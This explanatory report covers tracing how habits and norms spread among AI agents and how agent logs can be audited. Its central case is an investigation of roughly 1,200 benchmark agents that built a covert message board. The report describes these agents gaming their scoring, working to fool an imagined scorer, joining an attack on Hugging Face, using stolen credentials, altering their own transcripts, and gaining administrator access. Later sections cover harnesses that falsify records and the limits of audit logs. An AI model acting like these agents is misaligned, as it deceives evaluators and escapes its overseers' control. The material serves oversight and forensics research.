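To estimate such percentages, the engineer needs snapshots of the whole group as well as a list of events. In the urn, a snapshot is a count of the balls. If seven of the first ten draws were red, the urn holds eight red balls and four blue, and red has an 89% chance of ending in the majority, whatever the order of the draws. Someone who knew only that the first draw was red would put the chance at 75%, so the count at draw ten is a better guide than the first entry in the log.

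For the firm's agents, a snapshot would need to include each agent's memory entries, current context, instructions and model version, as well as which agents can read which channels. The engineer runs the agents from the snapshot many times, with fresh random choices each time, and counts how often they settle on each label. Repeating this from later snapshots shows roughly when one label became the likely outcome. Rerunning from the same snapshot without one message or one set of agents gives an estimate of their effect.

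A single rerun provides almost no evidence here because, if the outcome was a matter of chance, the label may change for reasons unrelated to the message the engineer removed. Reliably detecting a change in a label's probability from 50% to 60% takes about 400 runs of each version. Replaying the recorded outputs doesn't help either, because it reproduces what happened without showing how likely it was.

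Measuring how single agents respond can replace some of these reruns. Baumann and Starnini asked their model 200 times whether to share, for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. The answers let them predict how far posts would spread in the full simulations, and usually how many first sharers it took to tip a network. Predictions that used only the proportion of sharers, and not the number of contacts, were often badly wrong. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. These agents had no memory of their earlier decisions, so forecasting would be much harder for agents with months of stored notes.

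Reruns could also show whether the firm's label and its habit arose differently. Suppose the engineer restores the group's state from the first week and runs it 400 times. The agents settle on "flaky" in half of the runs and "known issue" in most of the others, but they come to skip failing tests in nearly all of them. The label is then a convention that could easily have been different, and searching for its author is a waste of time. The skipping lets bugs through, and it comes from something already in place that week and shared by all the runs, such as the instructions, the model or an early memory entry.

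## What investigators reconstructed from the records of 1,200 agents in July 2026

The investigators of the July 2026 incident had a copy of the message board and the transcripts of most of the agents that used it, but no snapshots to rerun and no provenance graph. Wijk and colleagues used the board and transcripts to trace several of the group's norms to their first known appearance. This is the fullest test so far of retrospective tracing on a real group of agents.

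On July 7, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, attack its target through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. The agents noticed one another on the shared Artifactory server, and between July 8 and July 13 about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate any flag, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got it. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly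 hoping for clues about how the scorer worked. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### The board and the transcripts

The agents wrote their messages as directory names on the server. OpenAI copied that part of the server on July 20, when it held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of the entries began with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of files, since a directory name can hold only a little text. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 ordinary messages.

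The "zz" prefix was itself a convention. The agents' usual tool for reading the directory listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The board's founder may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked" that it saw when it first found the directory. The convention also made the investigation much easier, because a simple text search could separate messages from everything else. That search would miss any agent that ignored the convention, so the investigators examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. Most seemed related to cheating but did not look like deliberate messages.

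The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found most of these by searching for the board's address followed by "zz". The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that made up about 5% of the agents involved.

A board entry had a time but no reliable author, because any agent could post under any name, and the copy of the board did not show who had read it. A transcript showed what one agent read, thought and wrote, but gave only approximate times for the start and end of the run. The investigators had to match board entries with transcripts to work out who had learned what from whom.

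### Putting times on the transcripts

Agents sometimes saw the real time while working, for example when they ran a command that prints the date. The investigators extracted these sightings and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw the time t(a) at step a and t(b) at step b, the estimate for a step k between them is

t(k) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) × (k − a)/(b − a)

An agent that saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 140 would therefore have reached step 120 at 14:05. The formula assumes that all steps take equally long. If the agent had spent the first nine minutes waiting for one download, it would really have reached step 120 at about 14:09.

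To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times come in clusters and a hidden one usually had a close neighbour. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

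Errors of a few minutes in the recorded times can matter on this board, where agents sometimes copied an idea within minutes, but not for a habit that took days to spread. Several agents seem to have discovered one technique separately, and the investigators could not rule out that wrong times had put those discoveries in the wrong order.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The investigators used the board to check for missing transcripts. Every message must have had an author, so if no transcript shows a message being written, the transcripts are incomplete. The investigators randomly selected 100 messages that were not files and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

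The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found a likely author but not the action. Some of these authors had written the message after their transcript broke off. Others had lost part of their transcript when the system reset the container, the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works. One agent had lost two of the sampled messages this way, and its later reasoning mentions finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. For one message the search found no author at all. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures must be off by one.)

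From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is reasonable but slightly less certain than it sounds, because about one sample in 27 would have one miss or none even if the true share were exactly 95%.

The check worked without cryptography because the server and the system that recorded the transcripts had kept separate records of the same events. Anyone with two such records can do the same. The check does not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, including in at least one other directory on the server, on external file-sharing services and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on Artifactory, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check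 carefully.

### What changed with the fuller set

The investigators eventually had 1,300 transcripts, but they started with about 80 on their first visit, at the end of July. OpenAI added about 200 more before they left. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems.

During the second visit, an early version of the completeness check showed that many records were missing. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 by searching harder. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set of records covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied nearly all the missing records.

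The fuller set of records changed the investigators' account a great deal. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a name used by two agents. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. PHASEONE10841 had founded the board. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), and received a file of notes from the founder. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents who accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and the investigators could follow these chains in the fuller records. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that led back to PHASEONE[big].

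Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the team didn't learn about the structure of the agents' projects, the agents' tampering with transcripts, or PHASEONE[big] until the third visit. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these findings on the last day of that visit.

The smaller set was misleading because of both its size and how OpenAI had chosen it. A search for signs of a break-in finds agents breaking in but tends to miss agents that spent days studying the scorer, even though this research was the reason for the break-in. The engineer with the flaky tests could make the same mistake by requesting only the transcripts in which an agent skipped a test, since Agent A's message might not be in any of them.

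### Mailboxes

By the evening of July 9, the board had become hard to read because nearly every message was in one directory, and the list of names had grown to 14 megabytes. At 21:13 (all times are UTC), an agent called AIC71C created a directory for replies to itself, zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET, and announced it on the board, mentioning the length of the list. No agent ever posted a message in the new directory.

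About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same problem. It considered asking other agents to put their replies in a directory of its own, noted that this was "not the existing convention", and thought it might introduce a new one. (The wording is the investigators' paraphrase, because OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning they could publish.) The agent created zzINBOX23619E and posted instructions. A few minutes later it wanted to reach 23619B, which apparently had the same task, but it found no inbox under that name and posted to the main list as before. About five hours after that, 23619B began to use 23619E's inbox, and by July 11 23619B had its own inbox too.

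An inbox called zzINBOX_H3BLOSC appeared about eight hours after 23619E's. Seven minutes later, another agent looked inside it, reasoned that an inbox would probably be shorter than the full list, and decided to use "this new convention". The agent created zzINBOX_CURR25167X, which eventually collected 124 entries. This is the earliest case the investigators found of an agent clearly copying the idea.

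The agents' reasoning supports the conclusion that the fourth mailbox was copied from the third, but not that the second was copied from the first. As far as anyone can tell, the first mailbox, AIC71C's, had no influence on the rest. Someone who saw only the directory names would probably conclude that each mailbox was copied from the one before. Two agents arrived at the same solution within five hours, so a third might well have done so even if neither had existed. The likely cause is the overlong list, which every agent on the board had to deal with.

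The evidence that 23619E invented its inbox independently is good but not conclusive. AIC71C had announced its mailbox publicly, and 23619E could have seen the announcement but no longer had it in context when it came up with the idea. Searching 23619E's transcript for the earlier mailbox's name would show whether the agent had read it. It is also unclear where H3BLOSC got the idea. Its directory name begins with "INBOX", like 23619E's, rather than "MAILBOX", which hints that it copied 23619E. But all these agents probably ran on the same model, and that model may be more likely to produce the word "inbox", much as the Llama groups tended to choose the letter M.

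### Holds and vetoes

These agents shared equipment and developed rules to avoid ruining one another's work. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a shared item. The announcement of the first mailbox ends with "HOLD_ours", so holds were in use by the evening of July 9, but Wijk and colleagues do not identify the first one. Their text search counted 3,810 coordination messages between July 7 and July 13, a category that also includes plans, assignments and confirmations. Even a count of holds alone would not show whether anyone obeyed them.

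The best evidence that the rules affected what agents did comes from a team that had placed a modified program on the server. The copy disappeared, and B, the agent that owned it, did not answer. Another member, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it. In its reasoning, D weighed the rule that only one agent should write to that location against the downside of leaving it empty. D then looked for a precedent and recalled that an agent called C had waited a certain length of time before acting in a similar emergency. D decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing there itself.

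This episode has most of the elements of a norm. D expected others to object if it broke the rule, looked to past behaviour to judge what exceptions were reasonable, and gave the others a chance to stop it. Someone reading only the messages would see a countdown, an upload and a thank-you, but not that D was following a precedent, which explains how the practice passed from one agent to another.

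Elsewhere the rules were weaker. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another noted that many agents were violating a hold but decided to respect it anyway. When somebody changed shared files despite a hold, the agent that had issued the hold described the culprit in its reasoning as reckless or malign and decided to post a veto. Such complaints are relevant to the definition that Anagnou and Salge propose because they are evidence that members penalise one another for breaking a rule.

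The rules could also restrain an agent or encourage it, depending on what others had posted. One agent had found a way to send email and planned to write to the owner of a private dataset. It first asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO", and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But an agent that had obtained access to a cloud computing service reasoned that there were no holds and that nothing on the board prohibited using the access. It treated the other agents' silence as permission, although none of them had the authority to give it.

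Nobody knows how much of this the agents invented. Words like "hold" and "veto" are common in human engineering teams, so the models had very likely read about such rules in training. Investigators could see when agents began to use these words on the board, but not whether the idea was new.

### Signed messages

At around 07:00 on July 13, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. A different agent reasoned that the board had no authentication, so anybody could post under any name. At 07:33, agent CDA23 posted a public key and a signed message announcing that, because of the spoofing, future go-aheads would need a signature.

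The scheme used Ed25519, a standard type of digital signature. An agent posted its public key next to its name and ended each message it wanted to authenticate with a signature. A valid signature did not show that the agent had a right to the name. If an impostor had posted a key under CDA23's name first, the impostor's signatures would have been just as valid. Agents that already knew CDA23 could have objected, but a newcomer could not have detected the impostor.

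Signing spread quickly. Within two hours and 18 minutes of CDA23's first key, the board had public keys under 19 names, and by the end of the day it had 429 valid signed messages under those names. CDA23 wrote 90 of them, while three names had only one each. Two of the keys appeared 1.2 seconds apart, far too close together for one agent to have read the other's post and copied it. Both agents were presumably reacting to something earlier, such as CDA23's announcement.

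In the transcripts, one agent checked CDA23's first signature and two later ones, then posted that it had verified them and would hold. Another was inspired to create its own keys but intended to use them only for important go-aheads and acknowledgements. A third considered checking a signature but ran the requested script without doing so, then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Because agents could act on signed messages without verifying them, counting those messages overstates how much protection the scheme gave.

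The investigators believe that CDA23, which was coordinating other agents that day, introduced signing largely so that agents could prove who had issued a hold, a veto or a go-ahead. If so, the signing norm grew out of the earlier rules. But the investigators never found the agent behind the name. Its transcript was missing from the smaller set, and they ran out of time to search the fuller one. They know when the first key appeared and what reason CDA23 gave, but not whether it came up with signing itself or got the idea from another agent.

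A later group of agents found the board after July 13, learned to sign messages from the first group, and sent many more signed messages. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue this because it happened outside the period OpenAI had set for the investigation. The board itself had come back on July 8 after OpenAI erased every message, but the later agents apparently learned to sign from messages that still existed, so erasing those might have stopped the signing, at least for a while.

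### What the messages could not show

The findings about the three norms depend on different parts of the record.

| Finding | Evidence it rests on |
|---|---|
| No agent used the first mailbox | Board entries |
| Agents posted 19 public keys and 429 signed messages | Board entries |
| A name on the board usually refers to one agent | Board entries matched to actions in the transcripts |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Transcripts, as classified by a model |
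| 23619E probably invented its inbox independently | Recorded reasoning |
| The agent behind zzINBOX_CURR25167X copied an existing inbox | Its actions and its recorded reasoning |
| D followed a precedent when it broke the ownership rule | Recorded reasoning |
| Most agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer | Recorded reasoning, as classified by a model |

Even dating the board's first message may depend on the founder's reasoning. According to OpenAI, the first message written as a directory name after the server was rebuilt appeared at 16:01 on July 8. Wijk and colleagues date the founder's first message to about 23:00, and report that the founder had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create directories and had made some as tests. The entry at 16:01 may well be one of those tests. If so, OpenAI's date is when the technique was first used, and the agents began communicating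 with it seven hours later. A test directory and a message look the same on the server, and only the founder's reasoning shows when it had the idea of leaving a message.

An agent's reasoning is evidence of what it believed, but the belief could be wrong. When other agents began to post, the agent that had started the message board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. They had actually found its board and joined in. An investigator who relied on the founder's conclusion would have recorded dozens of independent inventions instead of one that many agents copied.

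To find out who had read what, the investigators had a model pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each stretch of the transcripts. Matching these produced a database of messages with known writers and readers. It resembled the provenance graph that Wang and colleagues recommend, but was built weeks after the events. The database contained about 110,000 messages, although the board had only about 70,000 messages and files. The investigators think the excess came mostly from messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly from duplicates. The model also scored how much each message changed its reader's behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores are only informed guesses, because the internal research model was locked away and nobody could rerun a reader without the message.

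The agents' motives are even less certain. The investigators had a model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. The investigators had no time to examine these tags closely, so the exact figures could easily be off, but the pattern is probably right because it fits the long effort to fool the scorer.

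### Six days and $400,000

A team of three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI paid for the computation, about $400,000 worth at its usual prices, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the third visit, the investigators could process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times their original limit. They could not have attempted the work in that time without AI.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often left out the most important findings. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description,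 and the model's analysis did not plainly describe this as deceptive.

The investigators checked what they could by hand and found no case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. On *LessWrong*, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked whether they could have used another company's model. That would have been a sensible check. Models from different developers can make the same mistake, but another company's model would have been less likely to favor OpenAI's agents, and the investigators could have read the records themselves wherever the two models disagreed.

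These weaknesses affect some results more than others. Anyone with the board data can recount the signatures. The mailbox histories rest on a few passages of reasoning that a person can read in full. Claims that something was rare or never happened are the least secure, because they depend on a model having found every instance in more text than anyone could check.

OpenAI had also limited the investigation to seven questions, none of them about training. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough inquiry would require running the models involved, searching their training data for similar incidents, and ideally retraining models without parts of that data to see what changes. With that access, the investigators could have tested whether a new group of agents would invent mailboxes and holds again on an empty server.

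Greenblatt expects such investigations to get harder, because groups of agents will grow and may stop reasoning in words that people can read. Losing readable reasoning would make norms especially hard to trace. If the team had had only the board, it could still have put the two mailboxes of July 9 and 10 in the right order, but it would very likely have mistaken the second for a copy of the first.

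## Whether agents can falsify or escape the record

The investigators could tell that 23619E probably thought of its inbox independently because its transcript included its reasoning. Such evidence depends on accurate and complete transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts from July and that other activity had never been recorded in them. Someone who traces a habit through such records can therefore reason correctly and still name the wrong agent as its source.

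### Four ways a log can mislead

Suppose the engineer's signed log indicates that A was the first agent to suggest skipping failing tests, but D had suggested it a day earlier. This could have happened in four ways.

| What went wrong | Example | Would hash chains and signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed an entry later | An administrator reworded D's message after the bugs came to light | Yes, if an outsider holds an anchor from before the change |
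| The entry was false when written | The harness recorded different words from the ones D sent | No |
| Nobody recorded the event | The logging program crashed for a minute and missed D's message | No |
| The event happened in a place nobody logs | D left the tip in a shared folder outside the gateway, and A read it there | No |

A harness hashes and signs whatever it writes, so a false entry gets a valid signature, and an event that was never entered leaves no broken link in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of their flight recorder. Their design would reveal a missing batch of events, but not the deliberate omission of a single event from a batch.

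An entry can also contain too little information, as when it records D's message without the text. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable.

### Why a log with a missing violation still verifies

Zhao proves that no amount of signing can make up for a missing entry. In the proof, an auditor checks a claim such as "a person approved every email the agent sent", and may answer that the records support it, contradict it, or can't settle it. The agent and the team running it write their own log, and may leave actions out but never invent any. The auditor must never call a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

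In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In another, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who has only the log must give the same answer in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent email c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the auditor can only answer that the log is not enough to decide the claim. Signatures and anchors don't help, because the agent signed the same two entries in both histories and an anchor is a hash of those entries.

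Zhao points out that one authentic record of an unapproved email can be enough to contradict the firm's claim that every email was approved, if the list of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because it takes evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. The claim "A was the first agent to suggest skipping tests" is hard to support for the same reason, since it means that nobody suggested it earlier. A signed message proves that A made the suggestion, but no number of signed messages proves that A was first.

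### Twenty-eight false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, a harness for coding agents, a hash chain over its own record, then made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement the model had never produced, saying that every test had passed. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification, but a ledger the researchers kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

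The hash chain could not catch the falsehood, because the harness computed the hashes after the falsehood was already in the text. The ledger succeeded because the researchers placed recorders at two points the harness could not avoid, its calls to the model and its actions on the computer. One recorder logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every program started and every file changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating ledger entries missing from the record as omissions and record entries missing from the ledger as inventions or rewordings.

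That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder one, they fixed all their rules in advance and ran three harnesses 84 times in total with another company's model. They then copied 66 of the 84 records and altered each copy in one place. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations and found nothing invented in the 84 originals.

It did find real omissions in 15 of the originals. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with that model. Nobody had tampered with the saved records, and they looked complete. An engineer reading such a record could miss an agent's first attempt to skip a test.

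Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Three AI models each looked for a single altered passage in 115 records. The model with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Neither of the two models tested on the records with a missing reply could tell them from genuine ones.

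Most firms have only the harness's own record. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept no protected log. The EU's AI Act doesn't solve this problem because, according to Zhao, it requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify who should write the records used to settle a claim.

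These experiments used single agents on coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They show that a second record exposes false and missing entries in one agent's run, but they didn't test whether it would help trace a habit through a group of agents over weeks.

### Three records of one email

Zhao constructs an example of how separately written records can settle a claim. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first makes this precise by requiring that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March match a permission, called a grant. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand. The agent, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway each write a separate log, and the gateway's log lists what it delivered.

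For one email, all three logs are consistent. The server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway delivered the email, and the recipient and hash match, so this email followed the policy. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that email alone contradicts the firm's claim.

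Two other emails remain unresolved. One may have had a grant, but the firm lost that hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The other appears only in the gateway's records, which list four emails with attachments. The agent's signed log lists three, even though it passes verification. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To tell which happened, the firm would need a gateway that also records which program sent each email.

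The engineer could do the same with agents' transcripts, the gateway's list of channel messages and the memory store's own list of writes. A store entry that no transcript accounts for would reveal a gap, though not necessarily who wrote it. Wijk and colleagues used the same principle when they matched messages on the board with transcripts.

### Altered and missing records in July

Agents altered what the system recorded in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 July transcripts, about 7%, so parts of those transcripts don't match what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in doing this. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scoring. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer they imagined, not people.

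The alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which often described what they were doing. But the count of 96 is probably too low, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the message board's founder. These entries were false when written, so signing each entry as it was recorded would have certified them too.

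Many agents also wanted to remove or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no case of an agent succeeding by July 13. Agents could access some logs of their own actions and often edited them, but this did not affect the investigation because a separate system had recorded the transcripts the investigators used. This separate record was more useful than a hash chain on those logs would have been, because a hash chain could have revealed the edits but could not have restored the original text.

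A perfect deletion might leave no trace, but the investigators say they would expect to see some attempts of middling skill between crude tests and perfect concealment, and they saw none. This argument is good for the period they studied but weaker for the following week. OpenAI confirms that its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure, and by July 19 agents had administrator access to the machines that held the board. OpenAI copied the board a day later. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but the investigators had no transcripts from those days and can't rule it out. If OpenAI had anchored the board by giving an outsider a hash of its contents on July 13, anyone could now check whether the entries from before that date had changed.

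Some activity is missing from the record. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets of the agents' containers erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Agents also exchanged messages and files in places that the copy of the board doesn't cover. The investigators searched the transcripts for such channels but found one only by chance, during a separate search for agents trying to delete messages. Both searches may have missed others.

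They believe that these channels carried a small minority of the communication. Missing these messages hardly affects a description of what the group did, but it matters more for deciding who started something. Suppose 5% of messages are missing at random, and an investigator traces 20 norms that each began with a single message. The chance that at least one of those first messages is missing is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

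### What independent recorders can and cannot fix

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of agents, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. An agent can't do anything without passing through at least one of these points. Each recorder numbers the entries on each channel, so if the numbers jump from 41 to 43, an auditor knows that an entry is missing. The numbering works only on channels that have a recorder. In July, the agents made their message board out of a server meant for installing software, and few firms would think to put a recorder there.

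A stricter approach is to stop any action that the system can't record first. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes this for the component that permits or refuses agents' actions. If the recorder fails, the agents wait, so the failure leaves no gap in the log. Ordinary logging tends to keep agents running at the risk of losing records. For example, one policy program holds its logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when it runs out of room. Sharif's draft standard requires high-risk actions to be recorded in advance, but few firms would put A's chat message about flaky tests in that category.

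*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes records made at every decision point as "complete by construction". That description fits decisions that pass through those points, but it doesn't cover an agent that has found a way around them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Outsiders would then not have to trust the operator to keep recording on, but actions outside the gateway would still go unrecorded.

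In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's action issues a signed receipt for it, so the agent's operator doesn't control the record. But a service could collude with the operator to issue false receipts, and whoever runs the log could withhold some receipts. An empty log may mean that the agent was idle or that it used services that issue no receipts.

Dai and colleagues tested several weaknesses of their own ledger. In 14 runs, they set the harness to change failing test results to passing ones before the model or the record received them. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false results, but the log of programs run included the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result. The ledger can't verify the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends it to the model. An operator who controls the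 ledger could also rewrite it, so the researchers checked 708 calls against the model provider's own copies, and all of them matched. They also had a model try to add false passages that the comparison would accept. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, and all of them succeeded until the researchers changed one line of their code.

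Even if nobody can recover the missing events, it may be possible to estimate how many there are. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With logs, if one contains n₁ actions, another contains n₂, and m actions appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one log contains 80 actions, the other contains 60, and 48 appear in both, the estimated total is 100. Together the logs contain 92 different actions, so about 8 are missing from both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applied this family of methods to a system that lost records on its own. The estimated range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the researchers also had a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 when they had just the two activity logs.

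The simple formula assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. That may be roughly true when random crashes cause the gaps, but if an agent deliberately avoids both logs, the formula will underestimate how many actions are missing. Even with a correct estimate of eight missing messages, the engineer wouldn't know whether one of them was D's tip.

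### A test with a planted habit

Zhao proposes a test of auditing but has not run it. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete some fields, some entries or the whole independent record, and sign the shortened log again. They would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they correctly judged the records insufficient, how often they alleged a violation that hadn't happened, and how long each check took.

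Researchers could plant a harmless habit in one agent, let a group work together for a few weeks, and keep a full recording that the investigators don't see. In some groups, the first message would go through a channel that nobody logs. In others, several agents would start with the habit, so naming any one source would be a mistake. Some agents should also have a reason to hide the habit. One team of investigators would receive only the harness's signed log, and another would also receive an independent record.

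The comparison should measure how often each team confidently names the wrong agent. If the independent record makes this much rarer, firms have a good reason to keep one. If it makes little difference because the habits spread through channels that neither record covers, firms should spend their money on finding those channels before they sign anything else.

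## Whether a memory that blends many sources can be traced back to them

An independent record can confirm which texts B's memory process had in its context when it wrote its entry, but not which of them the entry came from. Besides A's message, the test log and the old note, the context would have held the process's own instructions and any older entries the harness retrieved. A list of all these texts would include every recorded text that influenced the entry, and probably some that did not.

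Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) prove this bound in *Forget the Lineage*, which studies how to make an agent forget a user's message. They treat the model as a function of its context, its weights and random choices, and record everything in the context as a parent of the new entry. If the original texts are independent of one another, a text that isn't among an entry's recorded ancestors can't have influenced that entry. The proof goes through the entries in the order they were written, showing that if nothing in an entry's context depends on the text, the entry doesn't either.

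The proof does not cover content that also reached the entry by another route. The advice to skip flaky tests, for example, could also have come from the model's weights or from a second message.

### Everything becomes an ancestor

Investigators of computer break-ins have also faced this problem. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presents BackTracker, a program that starts from something suspicious, such as an unfamiliar file, and traces back to the files and running programs that could have affected it. It draws the chains of events as a graph. In the paper's tests on computers set up to attract attackers, BackTracker highlighted how the attacker got in each time.

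A program that runs for days may read thousands of files and write thousands more. Any file it read could have affected anything it wrote afterwards, so the tracer has to assume that it did. Security researchers call the result dependency explosion, which *HADES* (2024) describes as "excessive amounts of false dependencies". Graphs can exceed a million links, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), but a survey of people who manage such tools suggested that an analyst can handle about 10 to 100.

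Merged memories multiply in the same way. If each entry has ten sources, and each of those is itself a merger of ten, then after four rounds an entry has up to

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

original texts behind it. The real number is lower when entries share sources, but then the entry's ancestors may include most of what the firm's agents ever wrote.

Ameur and colleagues measured this on long recorded conversations, with a small model that summarised each session after retrieving earlier memories. The average memory had 24.8 parents and 167.1 original messages among its ancestors, in conversations that averaged about 560 messages. If a share p of all messages is bad, the chance that a memory with f original messages behind it has at least one bad ancestor is roughly

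1 − (1 − p)^f

With p = 1% and f = 100, the chance that a memory has at least one bad ancestor is 63%. With a larger model and ten conversations, 73.0% of the memories had at least one ancestor among a randomly chosen 1% of messages. An engineer who knew that B's entry had a bad ancestor would have learned very little, since most other entries would have one too.

One remedy in computer forensics is to split a long-running program's activity into units, such as login sessions, and link inputs to outputs only within each unit. Memory systems can do the same by writing each memory from a short stretch of text. When Ameur and colleagues had the larger model write from four messages at a time, without retrieving older memories, the 73.0% fell to 3.8%, and the agent answered questions slightly better. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a stricter system, which writes each lesson from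 a single run, links it to the full record of that run and never merges it with other lessons. The store may then hold contradictory lessons, and the agent has to choose between them.

Splitting has a limit, though. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of forensic tools, concludes that only finer-grained recording solves dependency explosion at the root. But the smallest unit a language model's harness can record is one call with one context, and B's three texts went into a single call.

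### Asking the model, or comparing meanings

The easiest way to shorten the list is to have the model list its sources. *H-Mem* (2026) uses a prompt that requires every merged memory to list at least two source entries. B's entry would pass, since it could cite the test log and A's message, although only A's message recommends skipping anything. The model's list can also be too short. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks each memory twice, first against the sources its writer cited and then against the wider history before it. If only the wider history supports the memory, the memory is sound but its list of sources is incomplete.

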